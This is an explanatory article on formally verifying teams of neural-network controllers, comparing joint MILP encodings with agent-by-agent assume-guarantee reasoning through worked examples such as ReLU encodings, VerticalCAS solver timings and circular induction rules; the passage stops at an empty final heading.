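# Verifying multi-agent neural controllers jointly or agent by agent: how the cost grows with agents and time steps

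## Neural controllers, closed loops and the two ways to verify them

A neural controller, or policy, is a trained neural network that maps what an agent observes to the action it takes. Engineers train such networks to steer robots, drive cars and advise pilots, often by reinforcement learning, in which a program learns by trial and error to earn more reward. Testing shows only how a controller behaved in the runs someone tried, whereas formal verification aims for a mathematical proof that covers every run the model of the system allows.

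When several agents share an environment, there are two basic ways to construct such a proof. Monolithic (or joint) verification puts all the controllers and the environment into a single proof problem. This directly addresses whether the team is safe, but the problem grows very quickly. Compositional verification works on several smaller problems, typically one per agent, and combines the results into a claim about the whole team. These problems stay manageable, but their results do not always establish that the team is safe. A third approach estimates the probability of failure from sampled runs instead of proving safety.

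### The closed loop

The general model used here comes from Hosseini, Lomuscio and Paoletti (2025), in *LTL Verification of Memoryful Neural Agents*. Take n agents and count time in steps. At step t the environment is in some state s(t), a list of numbers such as positions and speeds. Agent i receives an observation oᵢ(t), which depends on the state and may leave parts of it out. Its policy turns the observation into an action aᵢ(t). The n actions together make up the joint action, and the environment moves to a next state:

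s(t+1) ∈ τ(s(t), a₁(t), …, aₙ(t))

Here τ is the transition relation, the rule for how the world responds. The formula uses "∈" instead of "=" because τ gives a set of possible next states. For example, wind may push a landing craft left or right, and a proof has to hold for both. The agents then observe the new state and the cycle starts again, which is why it is called a closed loop.

A feed-forward policy network uses only the current observation to choose an action. A recurrent one also carries a hidden state from one step to the next, so its action can depend on everything it has observed so far, and a proof has to track the hidden states along with the environment.

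In this model, the networks affect one another only through the state. Agent 1's action changes the state, agent 2 observes the change one step later and reacts, and agent 1 then observes the result of that reaction. *Learning Safe Control for Multi-Robot Systems* (Garg, Zhang and colleagues, 2023) writes the same model agent by agent, giving each robot its own state and equation of motion, plus a coupling term for the influence of the others. If the agents neither influenced nor observed one another, and each had only its own safety rule, n separate proofs would be enough to verify the system.

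The safety rule can also couple agents. Garg and colleagues distinguish local properties, which can be checked from a single agent's state, from global ones, which need the joint state. Staying clear of a wall or under a speed limit is local. Keeping every pair of robots more than some distance apart or the whole team connected by radio is global. Whether a local property holds can still depend on teammates. A robot that swerves to avoid another robot may hit the wall, so its controller alone may not be enough to prove that it stays clear of the wall, even though the rule refers only to that robot's state.

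### What a proof has to settle

Most of the methods use a horizon k, the number of time steps over which the property must hold. Bounded safety means that no run from any permitted starting state reaches an unsafe state within k steps, and unbounded safety means that no such run ever reaches one.

Verifying safety for runs of unlimited length is much harder than for a bounded number of steps. *Formal verification of neural agents in non-deterministic environments* (Akintunde, Botoeva and colleagues, 2021) proves that checking bounded safety for a single feed-forward agent is coNP-complete. A procedure that always finishes therefore exists, but every known procedure takes exponential time in the worst case. For runs of unlimited length, the paper proves that no general procedure exists. The proof builds a closed loop that imitates an arbitrary computer program, with the program's memory stored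 in the digits of the environment state. A method that could always tell whether the loop ever reaches a given state could also tell whether any program ever halts, which is impossible. Particular systems can still be proved safe for unlimited time, for example with an inductive invariant, which is a set of states that contains all the starting states and that no step can leave. If every state in the set is safe, the system is safe forever.

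One way to verify a neural controller is to check single decisions, leaving out the closed loop. *A Survey on the Verification of Reinforcement Learning Policies* (Marzari, Bartocci and Marchesini, 2026) calls this step-wise verification. In its example, a robot has an obstacle directly ahead, and the verifier checks whether any sensor reading within the noise limits would make the network choose "forward". Existing tools can do this without a model of the environment. But a policy that passes at every step may still end in a crash, because small errors accumulate over a long run.

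A verification method is sound if every system it verifies as safe is safe, and complete if it always determines whether a system is safe, given enough time. When a system is unsafe, a complete method can usually produce a counterexample, which is a starting state and a run from it to an unsafe state that an engineer can replay and study.

A proof must be sound to guarantee safety, so practical methods tend to give up completeness first. They over-approximate, tracking a set that contains every reachable state and possibly some unreachable ones. If this set contains no unsafe states, the system is safe. If it overlaps with an unsafe region, the method may be raising a false alarm, because the system may never reach the states in the overlap.

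A toy network from Hosseini and colleagues shows how such false alarms arise. It takes two inputs p and q, each between 0 and 1, and keeps a running value z that starts at 0. At every step it adds max(0, q − p) to z, subtracts max(0, p + q), and replaces a negative result with 0. The claim to prove is that z never exceeds 2. A quick method computes an interval for each term. The added term lies between 0 and 1 and the subtracted term between 0 and 2, so z can rise by at most 1 per step, which gives upper bounds of 1, 2 and 3 after one, two and three steps. The method can therefore prove the claim at step two, but at step three it can only return "unknown".

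In fact, z never leaves 0, because both terms use the same p and q, and the subtracted term is always at least as large as the added one. Interval arithmetic ignores the connection between the terms, and in this example its bounds become less precise with every step. An exact method has to account for that connection.

### From one ReLU unit to linear constraints

Exact methods usually target networks built from ReLU units. A ReLU (rectified linear unit) computes y = max(0, x), which leaves a positive input unchanged and turns a negative one into 0. The rest of the network computes weighted sums, which are linear, so the kink at zero is the only nonlinearity these methods have to handle.

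Suppose x lies between a lower bound l and an upper bound u, with l below zero and u above it. Akintunde and colleagues use a standard encoding with one extra variable δ, which may only be 0 or 1:

- y ≥ 0
- y ≥ x
- y ≤ u·δ
- y ≤ x − l·(1 − δ)

With δ = 1, the last line becomes y ≤ x. Together with y ≥ x, this gives y = x, and the first line then requires x ≥ 0, so the unit is on. With δ = 0, the third line becomes y ≤ 0, so y = 0, and the second line requires x ≤ 0, so the unit is off. For example, let l = −2, u = 3 and x = 1.5. Setting δ = 0 would require y ≤ 0 and y ≥ 1.5, which is impossible, so δ = 1 and y = 1.5.

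The result is a mixed-integer linear program (MILP), a set of linear constraints over real and integer variables that commercial solvers accept. To encode a run of k steps, the verifier copies the controllers and the environment once per step and connects the end state of each copy to the start of the next, which is called unrolling. The verifier then adds the constraint that the run reaches an unsafe state and has the solver search for a solution. Any solution is a counterexample. If the solver proves that none exists, bounded safety holds.

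The environment must also fit the format. Hosseini and colleagues replaced the trigonometric functions in their test environments with piecewise-linear approximations, so how well a proof applies to the original physics depends on the approximation error.

Good bounds reduce the work left for the solver. If l is 0 or more, the unit is always on, so y = x and δ is unnecessary. If u is 0 or less, the unit is always off. In the toy network, p + q cannot be negative, so one of the ReLUs can be removed before the solver starts. Hosseini and colleagues first run a fast interval pass to fix as many units as it can, then use the exact solver for the rest.

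### Counting the cases

The search may have to branch on each δ that remains. In the largest multi-agent test in Hosseini and colleagues, four agents must cover a set of landmarks without colliding over nine steps, and each agent has 16 ReLU units in two layers of eight. Suppose that the bounds fix none of these units in advance.

| How to divide the work | Queries | Binary variables per query | On/off patterns in total, at most |
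|---|---|---|---|
| One joint query | 1 | 4 × 16 × 9 = 576 | 2⁵⁷⁶, about 2.5 × 10¹⁷³ |
| One query per agent | 4 | 16 × 9 = 144 | 4 × 2¹⁴⁴, about 8.9 × 10⁴³ |
| One query per agent and step | 36 | 16 | 36 × 65,536 = 2,359,296 |

One more time step adds only 64 variables to the joint query, and a fifth agent adds only 144. But each new variable doubles the number of patterns, so one extra step multiplies that number by 2⁶⁴, or about 18 billion billion.

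The last row describes the same 576 on/off choices as the first, but the joint query multiplies 36 factors of 65,536 together, while the separate queries add them. *Compositional Neural Network Verification via Assume-Guarantee Reasoning* (Duong, Shriver and colleagues, 2025) describes the promise of compositional methods the same way, as reasoning about a sum of parts rather than their product.

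This exponential growth in joint cases is called state explosion, and it occurs even without neural networks. One robot on a grid of nine tiles has nine possible positions. Four robots that may share tiles have 9⁴ = 6,561 joint positions, and ten have about 3.5 billion. If each of the four can choose among five moves, the team has 5⁴ = 625 joint actions at every step. Marzari and colleagues count this growth among the main obstacles to verifying teams. *Toward Safe LLM Agents* (2026), a survey of agents built on large language models, reaches a similar conclusion for those systems, because verifying a property of the team requires reasoning about the joint execution of all its members.

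The table's totals are worst cases, and solvers rarely come close to them. A typical solver fixes a few of the δ variables, temporarily lets the others take fractional values, and checks whether this loosened problem has a solution. If it has none, the solver discards every pattern with those fixed values at once. How much work this avoids varies a great deal. *CLIP-and-Verify* (Zhou et al., 2025) cut the number of subproblems by 96% in some instances by tightening the bounds during the search. The worst case is still possible, though. *Learning to Split* (2025) notes that verifying networks of this type is NP-complete and that the computation required can grow exponentially with the size of the network. The table therefore shows why people want to split the problem, but it is a poor guide to how long any particular query will take.

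It also leaves out the environment, which can need binary variables of its own for kinked dynamics, collision tests and the choice of one discrete move from a network's output. Some of these variables would appear in the small queries too.

The more serious problem is that the small queries may not check the same property as the joint query. A query about robot 1 alone leaves out the other three networks, so it needs assumptions about how those robots behave. Suppose two robots approach a doorway. If the query allows robot 2 any physically possible behaviour, a proof about robot 1 is sound, but the attempt to find one will probably fail because robot 2 can often ram robot 1, even though the trained robot 2 might never do so. If the query instead assumes, for example, that robot 2 stops one metre before the door, the proof may succeed, but someone must then show that the trained robot 2 does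 stop there. The assume-guarantee rule formalises this pattern.

Splitting by step also loses the history. A query about step 7 must specify which states can occur at that step. Allowing every conceivable state can cause false alarms, while working out a tight set takes a separate computation that isn't included in the 2.36 million.

### Four meanings of "compositional"

Researchers use "compositional" for several ways of dividing a verification problem, and Pomalapally, Raeesi and colleagues (2026), in *Scenario-Based Compositional Statistical Model Checking for Safety Specifications*, point out that existing approaches to AI systems divide it in different places. Four of these divisions matter for judging the evidence on teams.

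Splitting the problem by agent is the relevant approach for multi-agent safety. In *Contract-Based Compositional Shielding for Safe Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2026), for example, each agent has its own obligation and may rely on all the others to meet theirs. The pieces depend on each other in a circle because the agents act at the same time in the same world.

Splitting the verification by branch of the execution is different from splitting it by agent. Akintunde and colleagues compare a "monolithic" with a "compositional" procedure, but their system has only one agent. In one of their examples, the agent crosses slippery ice, where each move can turn out in three ways, so nine moves allow up to 3⁹ = 19,683 sequences of outcomes. The monolithic procedure writes one large MILP with extra binary variables that select the outcome at each step. The compositional one writes many smaller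 MILPs and can solve them in parallel. This split is exact because each run follows only one branch. A bad run in any branch is a counterexample, and if the solver rules out bad runs in every branch, the property holds. In a multi-agent system, all the agents act in every run, so a good result for branch splitting does not show that agent splitting would work.

A third group of methods splits a run by time or subtask. *Verifiable and Compositional Reinforcement Learning Systems* (2021) divides a task among subsystems, each of which must get from its entry conditions to its exit conditions within its own time limit and with at least a given probability. *Scenario-based Compositional Verification of Autonomous Systems with Neural Perception* (Watson, Alur and colleagues, 2025) divides the taxiing of an aircraft into stretches of bright and dark conditions. The network that estimates the aircraft's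 heading was right on 91.25% of bright images but only 53.87% of dark ones, so a single average error rate would misdescribe both. The method therefore builds one probabilistic model per condition and chains the models together.

When a run is split over time in this way, the segments have to fit together at their boundaries. Pomalapally and colleagues, who assemble a car's route from road sections, found that their estimates depend on how well the states at the end of one section overlap with the starting states they had sampled for the next. Splitting time shortens the horizon of each query, but for a team, every query would still include all the agents.

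The last of the four methods splits a single network by layers. Duong and colleagues cut a network into consecutive groups of layers, compute bounds on the first group's output, and use those bounds as the input assumption for the next group. Their tool returns either "holds" or "unknown" for each property. In an evaluation with 7 networks and 140 properties, it verified nearly seven times as many problems as the leading verifiers, largely because it needs less memory at any one time. But the method relies on information flowing in one direction, from the first layer to the last. In a closed loop, the agents affect each other, so there is no first piece to start from.

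The word has at least one use besides these four. *Compositional Neural-Cyber-Physical System Verification in the Interactive Theorem Prover of Your Choice* (2026) separates a neural network from the physical system around it, giving the network to a specialised solver and the rest to a proof assistant, a program that checks proofs written with human guidance. With several agents, one would still have to choose whether to verify their networks together or one at a time.

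## The case for verifying the whole system at once

Engineers usually want to make a claim about the whole team, such as "no two of these aircraft ever come within 100 feet of each other". Joint verification proves that claim directly, without combining smaller results. People who build verification tools favor the joint approach mainly for this reason, and they accept harder computations in return.

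### Building the joint query

The joint query unrolls the whole system over k steps, with one copy of the environment and of every agent's network for each step. The first copy must start in a permitted state. Hosseini and colleagues write the procedure recursively, adding one more copy of the system to the constraints for step t − 1 to get those for step t.

The verifier adds the safety property last, in negated form. Suppose every pair of agents must stay more than a distance d apart at every step. The negation is that some pair, at some step, is within d. Four agents form six pairs, so over nine steps there are 54 possible violations. The verifier gives each violation a binary variable, requires at least one of these variables to be 1, and attaches the linear inequalities that describe that pair being too close at that step. Because the inequalities are linear, the collision zone needs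 straight edges, so a square or an octagon must replace a circle.

If the solver proves that the joint query has no solution, the team is safe for k steps. Any solution is a counterexample, which lists the starting positions and every agent's actions in a run that fails. Marzari and colleagues consider solver-based methods particularly valuable for debugging because they produce counterexamples. A counterexample from a joint query also shows how the agents' actions combined to cause the failure. One from a check on a single agent may depend on actions its real teammates would never take.

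### Properties that relate agents to each other

Collision avoidance is a global property because it depends on the difference between two agents' positions. Dong, Omidshafiei and Everett (2024), in *Collision Avoidance Verification of Multiagent Systems with Learned Policies*, describe a pair of agents by the position of one relative to the other and put both controllers and both agents' dynamics into one MILP. They solve it once for each of several directions to obtain a polygon that contains every relative position from which the pair would collide at the next step.

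If this polygon lies entirely inside the collision zone, the agents can collide at the next step only if they are already colliding. A pair that starts apart therefore never collides. For two agents trained to imitate Reciprocal Velocity Obstacles, an established collision-avoidance algorithm, the MILP computation took 11 seconds.

Dong and colleagues say that putting all the agents into one optimisation problem becomes computationally intractable as the team grows, so they check larger teams in pairs instead. Checking pairs suits collisions but is a poor fit for coverage, where every landmark needs some agent nearby, because whether one landmark is covered can depend on where all the agents went.

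Some properties depend on the number of agents. *Formal Verification of Parameterised Neural-symbolic Multi-agent Systems* (Kouvaros, Botoeva and De Bonis-Campbell, 2024) studies a game in which a colony needs a guard at every step. An agent loses 2 health points when it guards and regains 1 when it rests, up to a maximum of 4. If nobody guards, everyone loses 3. All agents start with 3 points and use the same small network, which determines whether an agent volunteers to guard.

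The researchers checked whether at least two agents could still be alive after a given number of steps. This was possible for a colony of two after two steps but not three, and for a colony of three at every horizon tested, up to five steps. The results differ because, when agents take turns, each agent in a colony of three loses 2 points and regains 2 in every round, while each agent in a colony of two loses 2 and regains only 1. Inspecting one agent's network would not reveal this difference, because the network is identical in both colonies.

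Marzari and colleagues define a team violation more narrowly, saying that a cooperative team fails if at least one agent's own policy produces a forbidden output. This definition suits rules that each agent can break by itself, but it does not directly capture failures in which two actions are acceptable alone and harmful together. The survey lists as an open question when agent-wise checks are enough for team safety.

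### Real teammates and exact answers

With a joint query, the engineer also doesn't have to guess how the other agents behave, because the constraints include their networks and so cover exactly the behaviour they can produce. The engineer still has to supply a model of the environment and a set of starting states, but agent-by-agent verification requires those too.

Verifying the whole system at once can avoid considerable work. In *Assume-Guarantee Verification of Strategic Ability*, Mikulski, Jamroga and Kurpiewski (2023) favour splitting the problem, but they name choosing the right assumptions and breaking up the property as the two main difficulties in applying their method. In one of their tests, a group of delivery robots had to keep their batteries charged until at least one package arrived. The researchers split this goal by guessing that the first robot had enough energy to deliver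 a package alone. The guess was good, but making it required some knowledge of the factory.

The other advantage is that an exact encoding gives no false alarms. Each solution is one complete run, so the solver cannot mix parts of different runs. Verifying all the agents in one problem can still give false alarms if the method is approximate. In an example from Dong and colleagues, one agent stands still and another steers around it, passing on either side. They analyzed both controllers together but represented the places the moving agent could reach as a convex set, which has no holes or gaps. Any convex set that contains both routes also contains the ground between them, where the other agent is standing. The method therefore could not prove safety, although none of the simulated runs ended in a collision.

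With an exact encoding, the proof also applies directly to the networks that engineers will deploy. *Formal Verification of Learned Multi-Agent Communication Policies via Decision Tree Distillation* (2026) describes direct verification of neural policies as intractable and instead verifies decision trees trained to imitate the networks. The trees reached only 78.2% accuracy using the agents' raw observations, so the researchers designed 50 additional input features to improve the match. Wherever a tree and its network still disagree, a proof about the tree does not establish what the real agent will do.

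### The 2020 work on strategic abilities

Joint verification can also determine what a group of agents is able to bring about. In *Verifying Strategic Abilities of Neural-symbolic Multi-agent Systems*, Akintunde, Botoeva and colleagues (2020) presented the first method for checking such properties in teams with neural components. Their tool, VENMAS, is part of a series listed on Imperial College London's software page, which began in 2018 with a verifier for feed-forward agents. Later versions handled recurrent networks and unpredictable environments, and the series was then extended to several agents.

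In this model, each agent perceives through a neural network and acts through ordinary program code. At each step, all the agents simultaneously choose actions that their code permits. The environment and each agent's private state then change, and each agent's network turns the new situation into a percept, a summary that the code can use. It makes sense to ask about an agent's strategy because the code may permit several actions for the same percept, whereas an agent whose network determined every action would have no choices to make.

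The properties come from a restricted version of alternating-time temporal logic (ATL), a formal language for describing what groups of agents can achieve. The restriction is that every property refers to a fixed number of steps, because the general problem without such a limit is undecidable. There are two basic operators. For a group Γ and a condition φ:

- ⟨⟨Γ⟩⟩Xᵏφ means that Γ can make φ true at step k, whatever everyone else does.
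- ΓXᵏφ means that Γ cannot prevent φ from being true at step k.

The difference is easiest to see over one time step with two aircraft, which in collision avoidance are usually called the ownship and the intruder. "The ownship can force safety" means that the ownship has some manoeuvre that is safe against every manoeuvre of the intruder. "The intruder cannot prevent safety" means that for every manoeuvre of the intruder, the ownship has some safe reply. The first claim implies the second, but the second does not imply the first, because it allows the ownship's manoeuvre to depend on the intruder's.

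To encode "some manoeuvre" in a MILP, the verifier creates one binary variable per option, requires exactly one of them to be 1, and applies only the constraints of the chosen option. For "every manoeuvre", it creates a separate copy of the next state for each option and requires all the copies to satisfy the rest of the formula.

As before, the verifier encodes the negation, which swaps "some" and "every". To refute "the ownship can force safety", the solver must find, for every manoeuvre of the ownship, some reply by the intruder that leaves the aircraft too close, so the counterexample is a tree of runs. If each pilot has two options at every step, the tree has two end states after one step, four after two and 32 after five. Akintunde and colleagues prove that the method is sound and complete for this logic, so it reports a failure exactly when the property fails.

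The test case was VerticalCAS, a prototype system that advises pilots to climb or descend. Both aircraft had the system, whereas in earlier work only the ownship had it and the intruder flew level. Each copy consists of nine networks, one for each possible previous advisory. Each network has seven hidden layers of 45 ReLU units, so one pass through one network per aircraft involves 630 ReLUs. The pilots could choose between two accelerations at each one-second step.

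Let h be the intruder's altitude relative to the ownship, v the vertical speeds and a the vertical accelerations. The altitude then changes as follows:

h′ = h − (v_own − v_int) − ½(a_own − a_int)

The ownship started descending at 5 feet per second while the intruder climbed at 5, so without acceleration h rises by 10 feet at each step. The tests started with h within 2 feet of −30, 10, 50 or 90. At −30 the intruder is below the ownship and climbs through the ownship's altitude, while in the other cases it is already above and moving away. "Safe" meant a vertical gap of more than 100 feet.

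The table shows how many seconds it took to check whether the ownship could force safety. The first number is for one large MILP, and the second is for a set of smaller MILPs solved in parallel. This second procedure, which the paper calls compositional, splits the problem by case and keeps both aircraft in every query. A dash means the run exceeded one hour.

| Steps | h near −30 ft | h near 10 ft | h near 50 ft | h near 90 ft |
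|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.04 / 0.33 | 0.08 / 0.39 | 0.05 / 0.34 | 0.04 / 0.48 |
| 2 | 0.53 / 1.67 | 4.17 / 4.07 | 0.16 / 13.63 | 0.16 / 13.88 |
| 3 | 303.35 / 104.29 | 994.45 / – | 0.67 / – | 0.85 / – |
| 4 | – / – | – / – | 3.20 / – | 3.40 / – |
| 5 | – / – | – / – | 9.63 / – | 9.22 / – |

The starting altitude affected the solving time as much as the number of steps did. The single MILP finished five steps in under ten seconds from 50 or 90 feet, but could not finish four steps in an hour from −30 or 10 feet.

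Akintunde and colleagues suggest that a single MILP with tight bounds can be shown infeasible quickly, whereas a set of small MILPs is faster when a counterexample exists, because finding one solution ends the search. They report that the small MILPs were more efficient from −30 and 10 feet, but the results from 10 feet are mixed. At three steps, the single MILP finished in 994 seconds, while the small MILPs, run in parallel, timed out. For the weaker property, that the intruder cannot prevent safety, the small MILPs took 565 seconds at the same point and the single MILP took 934. The researchers say it is hard to know in advance which version will be faster.

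These figures are now mainly of historical interest, since they come from a desktop computer with 16 GB of memory and a 2020 version of the Gurobi solver. A later method by Hosseini and colleagues handled four agents over nine time steps, but the networks were much smaller and the method did not address questions of strategy.

The aircraft test was also limited. Every run began 25 seconds before the aircraft would lose horizontal separation, so even the five-step runs ended 20 seconds before that point. The results show whether the pilots could create a vertical gap early on, but not whether they would avoid a collision.

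### Why a coalition's power resists splitting

Suppose two agents each choose one of two radio channels and succeed if they choose the same one. Together they can guarantee success by both choosing channel 1, but neither can guarantee it alone, because the other might choose differently.

Once the pair has a joint plan, the problem does split into goals that each agent can achieve alone, "agent 1 chooses channel 1" and "agent 2 chooses channel 1". But someone has to find that plan first, which is the hard part of the original question.

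Mikulski and colleagues give an example in which their rule for splitting fails even though the plan is known. Two trains share a tunnel, and a signal shows the number of the train that may enter. The trains can ensure that each passes through infinitely often by taking turns. After leaving, each waits to rejoin the queue until the signal shows the other's number. A separate check on train 1 cannot establish that it passes through infinitely often, because the signal could keep admitting train 2 forever, whatever train 1 does.

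Assuming that train 2 holds back does not solve the problem, because the rule allows an assumption about train 2 only if it is true of everything train 2 could do, and train 2 could choose not to wait. The plan works because both trains restrict themselves, but the rule leaves out that restriction when checking the assumptions. The paper concludes that "achievable coalitional goals may not decompose into achievable individual subgoals".

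Splitting the verification is difficult but can still work. The same rule succeeds if the goal is changed slightly to require that the signal show each train's number infinitely often. Each train is then responsible for making the signal show the other's number, which it can do by waiting.

Mikulski and colleagues offer a second rule, which splits a coalition into smaller groups and checks each group jointly. In one test, six delivery robots had to work in pairs because a single robot might not have enough energy to reach the storage area. Checking the full model ran out of memory, while checking by pairs took 0.36 seconds with one of the search methods. The rule can prove every true claim of this kind, but only because it allows a group to contain the whole coalition, and checking that group is the same as the joint problem. The robots and trains in these examples are small hand-written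 models without neural networks, so the timings don't carry over to neural controllers.

The coalition argument matters most when agents still have choices to make, as the pilots did. If every policy is fixed and always gives the same action for the same observations, there is no strategy to find, and verification only has to determine which runs can occur. The stronger argument for verifying such teams jointly is that collisions and coverage depend on several agents at once.

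### The limits of an exact encoding

This exactness requires the model to be piecewise linear, meaning it is made up of a finite number of linear pieces. ReLU networks qualify, as does the altitude equation in the aircraft test, because the time step is fixed at one second. Dong and colleagues likewise assume linear dynamics and leave smooth activations such as tanh to future work. Marzari and colleagues point out that Transformers, the architecture behind large language models, are not piecewise linear because of their attention and softmax operations. Even for models that qualify, the solver works with rounded numbers. VENMAS used Gurobi's default setting, which lets a constraint be off by up to one part in a million.

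Other systems need a piecewise-linear approximation first. Akintunde and colleagues note that it can be as close as one likes, but greater precision requires more pieces, which usually means more binary variables. A proof that ignores the remaining error covers only the approximate model, so the real system may still fail. Adding an error margin to every step can extend the proof to the real system, but the constraints then also allow runs that the real system would never produce, so false alarms become possible again.

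## The case for verifying each agent separately

Agent-by-agent verification checks each agent in a separate query that replaces the other agents' networks with a short statement about those agents. Together, the results prove a property of the team only if those statements are true and the reasoning connecting them is sound. The assume-guarantee rule specifies what an engineer has to check.

### The rule for two components

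The rule uses a triple, ⟨A⟩ M ⟨P⟩, where M is a component, A is an assumption about its surroundings and P is a property. As *Abstraction and Learning for Infinite-State Compositional Verification* (2013) defines it, the triple is true if every system that contains M and satisfies A also satisfies P. The simplest rule for two components has two premises:

- ⟨A⟩ M₁ ⟨P⟩: any system that contains M₁ and satisfies A also satisfies P.
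- ⟨true⟩ M₂ ⟨A⟩: M₂ ensures A, whatever the rest of the system does.

Together they imply ⟨true⟩ M₁ ∥ M₂ ⟨P⟩, which means M₁ and M₂ running together satisfy P with no further assumptions. Every run of the pair is a run of M₂, so A holds in it. It is also a run of M₁ in which A holds, so P holds too.

In the doorway example, P is "the robots are never in the doorway together", and A could be "robot 2 stays at least one metre from the door until robot 1 is through". The check on robot 1 must then show that it doesn't turn back into the doorway after crossing, and the check on robot 2 must show that it waits no matter what robot 1 does.

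The rule doesn't depend on how a component works inside. *Compositional Verification for Autonomous Systems with Deep Learning Components* (2018) proposed it for systems that combine neural networks with conventional software. *Assuring Learning-Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems with Foundation Models* (2026) still recommends the same procedure of verifying components locally and then checking that the guarantees of one satisfy the assumptions of another.

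### From two components to n

*On the Completeness of Compositional Reasoning Methods* (Namjoshi and Trefler, 2010) extends the rule to n components by arranging them in a chain. To prove that a team satisfies g under a starting assumption f, the engineer chooses statements h₀, h₁, …, hₙ such that f implies h₀ and hₙ implies g, then proves ⟨hᵢ₋₁⟩ Mᵢ ⟨hᵢ⟩ for every component i.

A convoy of trucks fits this pattern if each driver network observes only the truck ahead. The check on truck 1 might show that the truck never brakes harder than some limit. The check on truck 2 uses that limit to show that truck 2 never hits truck 1 and that its own braking stays within a limit. The check on truck 3 can use this second limit in the same way. Ten trucks need ten checks, each with one network.

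Checking an agent may also require information about only a few of its teammates. Mikulski and colleagues define an agent's neighbourhood as the agents that read variables it controls or control variables it reads, and their rule checks each agent against its neighbourhood instead of the whole team. A related paper, *Towards Assume-Guarantee Verification of Strategic Ability* (2023), reports a noticeable improvement in preliminary tests on large models whose agents had independent goals. Those models contained no neural networks.

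### Agents that rely on each other

A chain doesn't suit robots that react to one another, because no robot comes first. The circular form of the rule lets each agent rely on the guarantees of all the others. Write gᵢ for the guarantee of agent i. The proof then needs three things:

- Every guarantee holds at step 0.
- For each agent i, if all the guarantees have held up to step t, then gᵢ holds at step t + 1.
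- All the guarantees together imply that the team is safe.

This argument is an induction over time, though it looks circular. Suppose some run breaks a guarantee, and consider the first step where that happens. It can't be step 0. All the guarantees held at every earlier step, so the check on the agent whose guarantee broke shows that the guarantee also holds at this step, which is a contradiction. Namjoshi and Trefler prove their circular rules sound in essentially this way.

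A small example shows the arithmetic. Two robots move along a corridor, with positions x₁ and x₂ in metres from the middle. At every step, each robot moves halfway towards the mirror image of the other's position:

x₁(t+1) = ½x₁(t) − ½x₂(t)

x₂(t+1) = ½x₂(t) − ½x₁(t)

Robot 1 guarantees that −3 ≤ x₁ ≤ −1, and robot 2 that 1 ≤ x₂ ≤ 3. If both guarantees hold at step t, the lowest value x₁ can take next is −1.5 − 1.5 = −3 and the highest is −0.5 − 0.5 = −1, so robot 1's guarantee still holds. The same calculation with the signs reversed shows that robot 2's does too. So if the robots start within these limits, they always stay at least two metres apart.

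Without the assumption about robot 2, the check on robot 1 fails. If robot 1 were at −1 and robot 2 at −5, robot 1 would move to 2, far outside its limits. Robot 2 never goes to −5, but a check that leaves out robot 2's controller can't establish that by itself.

### Why the delay matters

The induction works because the check for step t + 1 uses the other agents' guarantees only up to step t. Without that delay, the method can wrongly certify almost any system as safe.

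Suppose each of two robots guarantees that it isn't touching another robot, and each check may assume the other robot's guarantee at the same step. The check on robot 1 then has to show that if robot 2 isn't touching any robot at step t + 1, neither is robot 1. This is true whatever the controllers do, because robot 1 can only touch robot 2. The check on robot 2 passes for the same reason, even if the robots are driving straight at each other. With the delay, the checks have to show that robots that are apart at step t are still apart at step t + 1, and they fail for controllers that drive the robots into each other.

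Abadi and Lamport (1995) point out in *Conjoining Specifications* that circular reasoning can establish any claim if the claim itself may be assumed. Their rule therefore requires a component to satisfy its guarantee through time n + 1 whenever its surroundings satisfy the assumption through time n.

They also show that circular reasoning can fail for claims that something will eventually happen. In their example, one process repeatedly copies the value of d into c, another repeatedly copies c into d, and both values start at 0. Each process guarantees that its value always stays 0 if the other's does, and together they do keep both values at 0. Each also guarantees that its value eventually becomes 1 if the other's does, but neither value ever becomes 1.

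The difference is that breaking "always 0" happens at a particular step, so one of the processes would have to break it first. Failing to reach 1 has no first step at which anything goes wrong, and Abadi and Lamport call it a sin of omission. A deadline removes this difficulty, because "c equals 1 at step 5" can fail only at step 5. The delayed check correctly rejects this property, since nothing guarantees that d equals 1 at step 4.

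A closed loop often already has this delay, because an agent observes the effect of a teammate's action one step later. Agents that exchange messages within a step can lose the delay. One of the rules that Namjoshi and Trefler analyse lets agents rely on each other within a step if they do so in a fixed order. For example, robot 2 may rely on the move robot 1 has just announced, but robot 1 may not rely on robot 2's move in the same step. *Contract-Based Compositional Shielding* instead verifies a whole set of circular contracts at once.

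Controllers may also update at different rates. *A Component-Based Simplex Architecture for High-Assurance Cyber-Physical Systems* (2017) adds an update period to each triple, so that an assumption at the start of a period supports a guarantee until the period ends.

### Guarantees that need help

A claim can be true of the team and still fail the separate checks because the guarantees leave out needed information. Namjoshi and Trefler illustrate this with two jugglers who pass four tokens in a circle. At every step, each juggler's left hand receives whatever was in the other juggler's right hand, and each juggler's right hand receives whatever was in their own left hand. All four hands start full, so they stay full.

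If each juggler guarantees only that its left hand is always full, the check fails, because juggler 1's left hand depends on juggler 2's right hand, which neither guarantee covers. The check succeeds once both jugglers also guarantee that their right hands are always full.

Namjoshi and Trefler prove that, with helper properties like these, a version of the circular rule can establish every true claim of this form. For two components, they also show that the helper properties need to refer only to variables the components share, provided the starting assumption does too. For robots, these properties could describe positions and speeds without referring to anything inside the networks.

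However, the result doesn't ensure that the helpers will be simple. In the proof, the helpers describe everything a component can do at its boundary with the other component, and this description may be as complicated as the original problem. Abadi and Lamport similarly say that their own rule helps only when a simple assumption about the other components is enough.

### Where the rule comes from

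In *Proofs of Networks of Processes*, Misra and Chandy (1981) studied programs that communicate only by sending messages. They specified each process by a pair of assertions, much like the conditions that hold before and after ordinary code runs, and derived properties of the network from those pairs. In a follow-up, *Proving safety and liveness of communicating processes with examples*, Misra, Chandy and Smith (1982) based the safety rules on induction over the number of messages sent, which serves the same purpose as induction over time steps does for robots.

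In an earlier version of *Conjoining Specifications*, Abadi and Lamport (1993) describe Misra and Chandy's result as the first they know of that could handle circular reliance for safety properties. They credit Pnueli's *In Transition From Global to Modular Temporal Reasoning about Programs* (1985) with first writing assumptions and guarantees in temporal logic, a formal language for stating that something is always or eventually true.

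Clarke, Long and McMillan (1989), in *Compositional model checking*, brought the idea to model checking, in which a program automatically explores a system's possible states. They say the main difficulty is that "local properties are often not preserved at the global level". To solve this, they replace a component's surroundings with "interface processes", which are usually much simpler, and ensure that whatever holds for the component in this reduced setting also holds in the complete system.

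*Modular Control Plane Verification via Temporal Invariants* (2022) later applied the same induction to computer networks, verifying traffic routing one router at a time. Its guarantees refer explicitly to time, so the proof for each router can assume the guarantees of other routers without a fixed order among them.

### What it offers for neural policies

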